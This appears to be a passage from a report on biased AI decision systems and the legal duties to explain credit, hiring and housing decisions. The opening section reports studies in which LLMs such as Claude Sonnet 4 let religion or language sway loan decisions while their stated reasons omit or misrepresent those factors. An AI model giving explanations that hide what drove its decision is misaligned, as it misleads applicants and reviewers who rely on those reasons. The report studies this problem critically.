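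The unmentioned factors shifted acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For two versions of an application with identical finances, its explanations described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by her creditworthiness in the other. Two versions of Google's Gemma favored applicants who seemed proficient in English by 3.5 and 4.8 points, and language skills can be a proxy for national origin.

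Mentioning a characteristic doesn't prove that the model handled it properly either. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's likely background and then called it irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues counted these dismissals as mentions, so their method would not flag the bias if the background influenced the decision anyway.

### Which groups are favored, and how often

All the unmentioned gender and race effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found favored women and minorities, but this isn't a general rule. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work histories. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of this gap came from descriptions in the résumés, such as "technical" and "understanding",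 which the researchers had also varied by gender. The models described the female versions as warmer and less assertive, but this largely echoed those descriptions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations of models. The 14 models they tested answered only yes or no, so they gave no reasons to check.

Models can favor some groups even when names are removed from résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models anonymized résumés from Singapore that differed only in languages, hobbies and other activities. The models tended to favor résumés that suggested a Chinese or white male candidate. They also tested whether asking for a short explanation before the decision would make the models fairer. On average, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly,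 from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models compared two résumés. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant pattern.

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) present the main evidence against widespread demographic bias. They tested 11 models, most of them newer than those in the earlier experiments, on scenarios from ten fields, including hiring and lending. Changing names or other signs of a person's demographic group reversed 2.2% of decisions on average. Trivial changes in punctuation or wording reversed about 5%, so the demographic effect was no larger than the noise. Irrelevant signs of prestige reversed 5.8% of decisions overall and 22.6% in finance.

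These results don't rule out the smaller effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Basu and Chakraborty tested each model on only about 100 demographic pairs, too few to reliably detect a shift of a few points. They also counted all reversals, whichever group gained. Arcuschin and colleagues measured the net advantage to one group in much larger samples, where random reversals tend to cancel out. Together, the experiments suggest that large demographic effects are not universal, and that stated reasons often don't reveal smaller effects when they occur.

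### Whether explanations help reviewers

Many organizations have a person check the system's recommendation. The reviewer usually sees one application at a time, with a plausible reason for the recommendation. Basu and Chakraborty imagine a system that recommends James Smith for his "strong technical background" but not Jamal Washington, whose résumé is otherwise identical. A reviewer who sees only Smith's file would find nothing wrong, since he does have that background.

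*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on explanations and biased advice. In it, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some cases they saw predictions from a standard model, and for others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also received heat maps of the chest X-ray as explanations.

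Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how the predictions changed it, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This was not statistically significant, though a moderate benefit remains possible. Even with explanations, the clinicians did much worse than they had without AI.

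The type of explanation may matter. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray affected the prediction, but it can't show that the patient's age did. Clinicians might have found it easier to challenge a list of reasons that included age. The study also measured whether clinicians reached the right diagnosis, but didn't measure whether they noticed unequal treatment of patients.

There is less evidence about hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. This suggests that having a human make the final decision is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show whether explanations would have helped.

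### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (AI and Ethics, 2022), Vale, El-Sharif and Ali examine whether post-hoc explanations can meet the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They argue that the methods can't guarantee the insights they produce and that nobody should rely on them alone to ensure fair outcomes.

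The problem is clearest for indirect discrimination, which concerns groups, while a local explanation covers one person. In the example of the lender with 10,000 applications, anyone with the decision records and the applicants' group membership can calculate the 18-point gap in approval rates, but no refusal letter will show it, and the gap would remain even if every letter gave a neutral reason. A letter citing length of residence doesn't show that group B moves more often, or that the lender lacks a good justification for using that factor.

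Explanations seem more relevant to direct discrimination, which depends on why a person was treated worse. But they can still hide discrimination or suggest it where there is none. A method may attribute a proxy's effect to an innocuous input, as in the example of the woman who moved house and changed jobs. SHAP with averages can also attribute part of a decision to an input the model doesn't use, so an analyst who included race in the calculation could find that it "contributed" to a decision even if the model never received it.

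However, inconclusive evidence can still be useful, and Vale and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations help in many cases. An explanation can identify a proxy worth testing. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend treating the factors they detect as candidates for an audit, not as findings of discrimination, because some may be legitimate.

An investigator can learn more from many explanations than from one. If length of residence were the leading reason in 40% of group B's refusals but only 10% of group A's, she would have good grounds to examine it. She could check how often each group moves, then change the length of residence in the applications and see which decisions the model reverses. This test would give direct evidence of how the model behaves, even if the original explanations were unreliable.

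A proxy's absence from the explanations is much weaker evidence. In the example with 200 applicants, a lender that compared refused applicants with those who had narrowly passed would give length of employment as the reason in all 40 refusal letters. An investigator reading those letters would have no reason to ask about house moves, even though house moves account for the gap between the groups.

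## Duties to explain a decision, and liability for a wrong explanation

The 40 letters citing length of employment gave a true reason, though they left out the cause of the gap between the groups. But under several laws, a letter that gives a reason the model did not use is itself a breach, so the applicant doesn't have to show that the decision was biased or even wrong.

These laws differ a good deal in what they require:

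| Law | Who must explain | What the person gets | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | The creditor | Specific principal reasons, or how to get them | The applicant and federal agencies |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Anyone who acts on a consumer report | Notice of the report, plus any credit score used and its key factors | Federal agencies, according to most courts |
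| Colorado SB 26-189 | The deployer | The system's role in the decision | The state attorney general |
| GDPR (EU) | The organization controlling the data | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | The person and data protection authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | National authorities |

### The standard for US lenders

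A US creditor must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give reasons when it refuses an application, closes an account, makes an account's terms worse or refuses to raise a credit limit.

The stated reasons must be the ones the system used to make the decision. Under the CFPB's commentary, a creditor that relies on a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

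Many lenders combine a model with human judgment, and the reasons they give for a refusal must then come from the stage or stages that led to it. If the applicant falls below the model's cut-off, the rejection letter must give factors that the model scored. If she passes the model but a loan officer turns her down, the letter must give the factors the officer considered, even if the model also scored them. If her score falls in a gray band and an officer refuses her after a further review, the letter must draw on both stages. Software that explains the model accurately can therefore still put the wrong reasons in the letter when an officer made the refusal.

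The letter in an earlier example clearly breaks these rules because it cites length of employment, which the surrogate penalized but the model did not use. It would still break them if it also gave three correct reasons.

Letters are also unreliable when the surrogate predicts approval for an applicant the model refused. The surrogate then contains no reason for the refusal, but the software still uses it to list the applicant's weakest factors, and will name the right one only by luck.

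Other letters are harder to call wrong. The commentary approves two ways of ranking factors and accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either. For the woman who had moved house and changed jobs, the two approved methods picked different reasons, and each version of SHAP agreed with one of them. A lender could therefore defend either letter. Her lawyer could reply that the commentary also forbids leaving out a principal reason, and that she lost 20 points for the move and 10 for the job change. The lender could avoid the argument by listing both reasons, since no rule limits it to one.

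The two approved methods suit a scorecard that assigns separate points to each factor. A neural network has no such points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, and the estimate may be wrong.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, which tell enforcement agencies how it reads the law. The first, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concluded that creditors may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A creditor's failure to understand its own model was no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB added that creditors must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model, and warned that this might not be possible for less interpretable models.

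The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with stock reasons for credit decisions. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, a letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender used her profession to predict her income. A lender that cut a customer's credit line because of where he shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, not just his "purchasing history".

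Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance at that point, and the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

After the withdrawal, lenders must still give a refused applicant accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute, Regulation B and the commentary. The circulars applied those sources and imposed no legal requirements of their own, as the CFPB acknowledged in the second one. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B ended the effects test for discrimination and changed two other sets of rules, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change to the notice duty. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, advises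 lawyers on how to keep using all 67 withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). A judge may find the circulars' reasoning persuasive but has no current CFPB position to defer to.

The main loss is the explicit statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. CFPB examiners were still requiring car lenders to do this in January 2025. But a lender that must give accurate reasons can hardly know that it is doing so without checking its explanations in some way.

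### Counting the wrong notices

The lender in the running example refused 4,360 people. Suppose auditors work out the reasons again directly from the scoring model. They find that the letter's main reason is wrong in 5% of group A's refusals and 20% of group B's. (These rates are a new assumption and don't follow from the fidelity figures.)

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal letters | 3,200 | 1,160 | 4,360 |
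| Share with a wrong main reason | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| Letters with a wrong main reason | 160 | 232 | 392 |
| Group's share of all refusals | 73% | 27% | |
| Group's share of wrong letters | 41% | 59% | |

The lender owes accurate reasons to every refused applicant, so sending 3,968 correct letters does not excuse the 392 wrong ones. Each wrong letter may be a separate breach.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1691d. Applicability of other laws* lets an applicant claim damages under ECOA or under a state law that covers the same wrong, but not both. If she wins under ECOA, the creditor pays her legal costs and a reasonable attorney's fee on top of any damages.

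The number of wrong letters affects the amount of punitive damages. Under the U.S. Code, the court must consider any actual damages, the creditor's resources, how often and how persistently the creditor failed to comply, how many people it harmed, and whether it acted intentionally. If all 392 applicants sued separately and each won the $10,000 maximum, the lender would owe $3.92 million. In a class action, the $500,000 cap would come to about $1,276 each. For a lender worth $20 million, the cap would be 1% of its net worth, which is $200,000, or about $510 each.

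Actual damages have no cap, but they may be small. The model would have refused these applicants whatever the letter said, so they can't simply claim the value of the loan. They have to show how the wrong reason harmed them. One applicant might have stayed in a worse-paid job because the letter gave her short employment as the reason. Another might not have checked his credit record, and so missed an error in it, because the letter left out the true reason.

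The notice rule treats 392 errors the same whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in group B. A court may weigh other relevant factors when it sets punitive damages, and these could in principle include the imbalance. The imbalance might matter more as evidence of intent. A lender that knew group B's letters were wrong four times as often, and kept sending them, would have trouble presenting the errors as accidents.

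Applicants also have to discover the error, and a letter that gives the wrong reason looks like a correct one. A woman who had spent 15 years in the same job would be suspicious if the lender cited length of employment, but most people would have nothing to alert them. Applicants have five years to sue. The statute allows extra time after an agency or the US Attorney General starts a case, but only for victims of the discrimination alleged in that case, so someone whose only complaint is a wrong reason might not qualify.

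Public agencies can access the model and the records, but individual applicants rarely can. Bank regulators, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission each enforce the rule against different kinds of creditors. They can refer cases to the Attorney General, who may sue over a pattern or practice of violations.

### Errors that the law excuses

Regulation B excuses a wrong notice that results from an inadvertent error. CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* gives clerical mistakes, calculation errors, computer malfunctions and printing errors as examples, but excludes errors of legal judgment. The creditor must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the mistake. Under the definition, which the law firm Rogers Towers quotes, it must also demonstrate that the error was unintentional and occurred despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it.

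This would cover a lender whose software update swapped two reason codes for a day, if its routine checks caught the problem and it sent corrected letters. A surrogate that gives group B the wrong reason one time in five, month after month, is harder to excuse because its errors are not a malfunction; an approximation is expected to miss some cases.

The lender might argue that each miss is an unintended calculation error, but it would also have to show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. It would struggle to do so if it had never tested its explanations, and if it had tested them and found a 20% error rate for group B, it would have known about the problem. The defense works best for a lender that tests its explanations regularly and fixes the errors it finds.

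ECOA provides a separate defense for a creditor that follows an official CFPB rule or interpretation in good faith, even if the CFPB later rescinds it. A lender could rely on this defense if it correctly applied one of the two ranking methods approved in the commentary, but not if its surrogate model misidentified the factors, because it would not have followed the commentary.

Lenders sometimes have another company send the notice. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender is not liable for that company's mistakes if the lender gave it the necessary information accurately and on time and maintained reasonable procedures. This protection would not help a lender that passed on a wrong reason from its own surrogate model.

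### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

A lender can give applicants the wrong reasons for a denial even without a sophisticated explanation method, as the settlement with the student lender Earnest shows. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) dates the settlement to July 10, 2025. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who declined an application had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu lacked some of the educational factors that Earnest's models used, so employees chose another reason when the real one was missing.

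Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application, without being able to see how the scoring model had reached its result.

Because the notices were a separate allegation, the Attorney General's Office could have pursued them even if approval rates had been equal. Earnest, which denied the allegations, paid $2.5 million to settle all of them together, so the amount paid for the notices alone cannot be determined. The Attorney General may choose to give some of the money to consumers. The settlement does not prevent borrowers from bringing their own claims.

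The remedies were more demanding than those the CFPB's examiners had ordered for car lenders. Earnest had to adopt methods to ensure that it used interpretable models and to make it possible to validate each reason on every notice. An average fidelity of 92% would not meet that standard, because it doesn't show which notices are wrong. Earnest also had to keep the inputs and the model's prediction for each application, which an auditor would need to check a notice later.

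### Credit reports, jobs and housing

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

These key factors explain the score, not the decision. Suppose a credit bureau gives an applicant a low score because of her high card balances, but the lender refuses her mainly because she recently changed jobs. The FCRA notice would list the balances, and the ECOA letter would have to list her recent job change. Under the CFPB's commentary, a creditor can't meet its duty to give reasons by disclosing the key factors. A landlord or employer has no equivalent duty under ECOA, so a rejected tenant may learn what lowered her credit score without learning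 why the landlord turned her down.

The FCRA's rules on adverse action notices are also harder for individuals to enforce. The Act allows people to claim damages for many breaches, but the section on these notices contains a clause that excludes such claims for failures to comply with "this section". Most courts have applied the exclusion to the whole section, which leaves enforcement to federal agencies.

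A job applicant whom a résumé-screening model rejects without using a consumer report gets no explanation under either federal law.

### Colorado's disclosure and review duties

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers more fields than ECOA but requires less detail about the reasons for a decision. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers a system if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision.

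A deployer must give notice that it uses such a system, which it can do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain their rights and how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

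The deployer doesn't have to give the principal reasons. A landlord could write to an applicant that a screening system scored her application and that he rejects everyone below a certain score. She would learn what role the system played, but not what lowered her score.

A wrong reason therefore does not in itself breach this duty. A deployer would be at greater risk if it misdescribed the system's role, for example by writing that an employee had weighed the whole file when she had just followed the score.

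A consumer who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but does not need its source code or other trade secrets. The reviewer must also be trained, look at the available primary evidence and not default to the system's recommendation.

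The act sets no accuracy standard for those factors. If the deployer takes them from the surrogate in the running example, the reviewer will start from the wrong main factor for one in five of group B's refusals. The primary evidence might reveal the mistake, but in the hospital experiment, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy even though the clinicians had the patient's details.

The consumer can also have inaccurate personal data corrected. This right doesn't extend to scores, predictions or opinions.

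A creditor can use a federal adverse action notice in Colorado if the notice also meets the state's requirements. A letter that gives only "length of residence" as the reason would not meet them, because it doesn't mention the automated system, but the lender can add a short statement about the system and the applicant's rights. A refused borrower in Colorado should therefore get both the principal reasons and an explanation of the system's role.

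Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with these duties in their insurance business. Most of the duties don't apply to health care providers and health plans covered by federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties. A breach is a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it leaves their existing claims intact. In discrimination cases, it divides fault between developers and deployers.

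### Colorado's rules and the xAI lawsuit

The governor signed the act on May 14, 2026, and the attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by January 1, 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The proposed rules came out on August 11, with a hearing set for October 26 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The legislature left the attorney general to clarify in these rules how deployers should describe a system's role and how the state's disclosures fit with federal notices. The rules could therefore make the disclosures more informative, but the act itself has no duty like ECOA's to give reasons.

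In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to challenge the state's 2024 AI law, which the new act repeals and replaces. Mills reports that enforcement was suspended as a result, and considers the new act's January start date uncertain. But an order suspending the old law would not automatically block the new one, so deployers would be unwise to assume that they can wait. As enacted, the new act neither requires impact assessments nor offers a defense to companies that follow a recognized risk framework, though Mills says it does both.

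### Explanations under the GDPR

In the EU, a person usually has to ask for an explanation of a particular automated decision. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to see her data and, for decisions covered by Article 22, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, meaning the organization that decides why and how to process the data, normally has one month to reply.

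Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

The word "solely" could have left people without an explanation when one company calculates a score and a bank acts on it. A human at the bank would sign off the refusal without knowing how the score was calculated, and the scoring company could reply that it had not decided anything. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 closed this gap where the bank draws strongly on the score.

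Who has to explain the result can therefore depend on where the model runs. If the lender in the running example runs the purchased model on its own computers, it is the controller and has to explain the result. If the developer keeps the model, calculates the scores and sends them to the lender, the developer may have to give the explanation. When a bank actually weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 may not apply.

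In the Austrian phone contract case, the CJEU held in February 2025 that an explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles the controller actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula isn't enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, so a counterfactual explanation is a natural choice.

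If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the person's interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. National law can't automatically rule out disclosure whenever a trade secret is involved.

The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation has to be accurate. If an explanation based on a surrogate model wrongly tells an applicant that two more years at her address would have got her the loan, she has not received a description of the procedure actually applied. Before the ruling, Fresz and colleagues concluded that existing methods did not fully meet the requirements of European law, especially on correctness. They also criticized the methods' confidence estimates, which are meant to show how likely an explanation is to be right. A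 company that knew its explanations were less reliable for some applicants could at least tell those applicants.

The number of wrong explanations depends on how many refused applicants ask for an explanation. If one in ten of the 4,360 in the example asked and the error rates stayed the same, the lender would send about 39 wrong explanations instead of 392.

Someone who receives a wrong explanation can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these rights. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles the person to compensation for financial and non-financial harm. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that the person must show that the breach caused them harm, but that the harm need not reach any threshold of seriousness. The controller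 is not liable if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

Compensation under Article 82 is not meant to punish, so there is no equivalent of ECOA's punitive damages. An applicant who read a wrong explanation, ignored it and lost nothing would probably get no money. A refusal to explain may help shift the burden of proof in a discrimination claim under EU equality law.

### Explanations under the AI Act

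Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe, among other things, any technical features that help to explain the output. Refused applicants have no rights under this article, though they may benefit if the lender understands its own system better. Fresz and colleagues criticize the standard as vague because the act does not define how much transparency is "sufficient".

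Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the act lists most of the high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits.

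This right can apply even if a human makes the decision, so it could help an applicant who may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because her bank weighed her score along with other evidence. But it applies only if no other EU law already gives her the same right. The act does not define how accurate the explanation must be, although one that named the wrong element as the main one could hardly count as meaningful.

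A developer that breaches Article 13 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The act does not list Article 86 among the duties that carry fines at that level, so the penalties for breaching it depend on national law. The affected person can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but the act gives her no right to compensation.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86 has any effect before then. Unlike Article 13, which is among the high-risk rules in Chapter III, Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, which applied from August 2, 2026, under the original timetable. A claimant could argue that delaying the high-risk rules doesn't delay her remedy, particularly as Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

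Article 6, which is in the delayed chapter, weakens this argument. It makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, but lets developers show that some of them are not. Until it applies, there are arguably no high-risk systems, and so no decisions that anyone could demand an explanation of under Article 86. It is safer to assume that people cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2, 2027, and should use the GDPR until then. Some may have to wait longer, because the act largely exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, until someone significantly changes their design.

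### Adequate for each person, or equal for every group

None of these laws requires explanations to be equally good for every group. They give rights to individuals, so a woman who gets a correct explanation cannot complain under them just because others in her group were more likely to get a wrong one.

A few provisions come closer to requiring explanations to be equally accurate for different groups. Colorado requires deployers to make their disclosures reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English, but this covers access to the information, not its accuracy. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer's instructions to cover, where appropriate, how well the system itself performs for particular groups. A model could be equally accurate for two groups and still have much worse explanations for one of them. The Earnest settlement requires annual tests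 for discrimination in the company's models and, separately, accurate reasons in its letters. It doesn't require Earnest to compare the accuracy of those reasons between groups.

A duty of accuracy toward each person can still narrow the gap. If the lender reduced group B's error rate from 20% to 5%, it would send 174 fewer wrong letters. Eliminating every error in group A's letters would prevent only 160. A lender that only wanted to limit its liability would have good reason to start with group B, even though group B receives only 27% of the letters.

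A duty that required only equal error rates could make explanations worse overall. The lender could meet it by letting group A's explanations deteriorate until 20% of them were wrong too, which would raise the number of wrong letters from 392 to 872.

The duty of accuracy has a different weakness, because accurate explanations can also be unequal. If one applicant must change four things to get a loan and another must change only one, letters that list the right factors meet ECOA's standard for both, even if the first applicant can do little with hers. To challenge that difference, she would have to argue that the explanation is part of how the lender treats her group. ECOA bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, which could include the refusal letter, but she would have to prove discrimination and not just a faulty notice.

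## Discrimination claims in the United States

A borrower whose refusal letter gives the wrong reason can win under the notice rules without proving bias. To win a discrimination claim, she must prove either disparate treatment or disparate impact. A false explanation can be evidence of intent in a disparate treatment claim. A disparate impact claim does not require intent, but the explanation still matters because it can help both sides find the part of the model that causes the harm, or mislead them about it.

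### When a false reason is evidence of intent

Employers rarely admit to discriminating, so US courts let workers prove intent indirectly. The worker first presents facts that suggest discrimination if left unexplained. The employer must then offer evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision, and the worker can try to show that this reason isn't the real one (that it is a "pretext"). The burden of proving intent stays with the worker throughout.

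The leading case on false reasons is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000). The company fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old factory supervisor, and replaced him with three people in their thirties, one after another. It said it fired him for keeping inaccurate attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate and that the director behind his dismissal had made derogatory remarks about his age. A jury awarded him $35,000, which the trial judge doubled because the jury had found the discrimination willful. An appeals court overturned the verdict, holding that a false reason did not prove that age was the real one.

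The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Reeves. Jurors who disbelieve an employer's stated reason may infer that the employer is covering up discrimination. Because the employer knows best why it acted, discrimination may be the most likely explanation once that reason is disproved. But jurors don't have to draw this inference. A judge can also rule for the employer without leaving the question to them if the record conclusively shows another, nondiscriminatory reason, or if the evidence that the stated reason was false is weak and there is abundant independent evidence that no discrimination occurred.

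Reeves sued over age discrimination at work, but courts follow the same steps for race and sex, and in many housing and credit cases.

### The honest-belief defense

An employer can defeat a discrimination claim even if its reason for the decision was mistaken, as long as the person who made the decision honestly believed it. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Employers, you don't need to be right* (2025) describes a company that fired a worker because it believed he had spray-painted graffiti on its trusses. He claimed he was fired because of his disability and his workers' compensation history. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, ruled for the company because it honestly believed he was responsible. The company did not have to prove that he was.

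Courts disagree about how carefully the employer must have checked its facts. According to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Clarifies Honest Belief Standard*, the Seventh Circuit accepts an honest belief even if it was foolish or baseless, while the Sixth Circuit applies a modified rule. A Sixth Circuit opinion published by FindLaw requires the employer to have relied "reasonably and honestly" on particularized facts. *Reeves* may also limit the defense. A *Petition* (2026) to the Supreme Court argues that the Seventh Circuit's version conflicts with *Reeves* because it leads judges to decide whether to believe the employer, which a jury should decide.

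### When software supplies the reason

Suppose hiring software recommends rejecting an applicant, and the surrogate model used to explain it gives short employment as the reason. A recruiter checks her résumé, sees that she just changed jobs, and rejects her for that. The software had actually marked her down for moving house. The explanation was wrong about the software, but it became the recruiter's real reason, so proving the surrogate's mistake doesn't prove that the recruiter lied. The defense would be weaker if the résumé showed 15 years in one job, because a recruiter who accepted the explanation without looking at the résumé could hardly claim to have relied reasonably on particularized facts.

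The applicant might argue that the recommendation caused her rejection even if the recruiter wasn't biased. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor influences the person who makes the final decision. But that theory depends on the supervisor's hostile motive, which a model doesn't have.

Often no recruiter makes the decision. If the software rejects applicants automatically and generates the reasons afterward, nobody acted on those reasons, so an honest belief in them can't explain the rejection. The employer can only argue that it honestly trusted the model.

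However, the claimant's argument from *Reeves* is also weaker, because it assumes that someone knew the true reason and gave a different one. A surrogate produces wrong reasons because it only approximates the model. In the lender example, 160 people in group A also received letters with the wrong main reason, which suggests an inaccurate tool more than an attempt to hide the true reasons.

At trial, the lender can also drop the reason in the letter and testify instead that the applicant's score fell below the cut-off, which is true and sounds neutral. The applicant can then challenge the change in explanation. The *Petition* argues that inconsistent explanations can themselves suggest discrimination. This argument is more persuasive when a manager keeps changing his account than when a lender corrects a software error.

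The best evidence of intent will therefore usually be about people, such as emails showing that staff rejected an explanation method because its explanations kept including length of residence. In the example with 200 applicants, the lender could choose between two approved methods, only one of which revealed the proxy. Choosing the other is lawful, but doing so to keep the proxy out of the letters would be strong evidence of intent. Knowingly sending group B worse letters would be weaker evidence, because the lender could know about the disparity without wanting it.

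Liability is harder to determine when the model itself reacts to race. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, changing the name on a résumé reversed some hiring decisions. *Reeves* repeats an earlier test that requires the protected trait to have had "a determinative influence on the outcome", and a reversed decision seems to meet that requirement. But the test also requires the trait to have "actually motivated" the employer, and an employer that told the model not to discriminate can plausibly deny any such motive. That denial would be much weaker if the employer had deliberately given the model race as an input.

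### SafeRent and the search for the practice

A disparate impact claim avoids these problems because it does not require proof of motive. The claimant has to identify a practice and show that it caused a disparity between groups. The defendant can then justify the practice, and the claimant can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose.

One of the best-known cases about scoring software concerns SafeRent Solutions, which sells landlords a score from 200 to 800 for each prospective tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. According to her complaint, the property manager refused her because her score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but the manager said it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She paid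 $200 a month more for an apartment in an area with more crime.

The rejection letter named the score but did not explain what had lowered it, and SafeRent did not disclose how it weighted each factor. Louis and her fellow claimants objected to the use of credit history, alleging that the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. They also alleged that SafeRent ignored the vouchers, which guarantee landlords part of the rent. SafeRent replied that credit history was only one part of its formula and that the claimants had no figures on actual rental decisions.

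The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) let the housing discrimination claims proceed. Judge Angel Kelley held that the claimants could challenge the use of SafeRent's score as a whole. At that stage, they did not need to know how the score weighted each factor, because only SafeRent could have told them. She left the question of which factor caused the disparity for later in the case.

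This approach helps people who have received bad explanations. In the example with 200 applicants, a claimant who trusted the 40 letters citing length of employment would challenge the wrong factor. The lender would answer that both groups change jobs equally often, and she would probably lose. If she challenged the whole score, she could use the lender's records to find the real cause. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, similarly lets a claimant treat a decision process as a single practice if she shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis.

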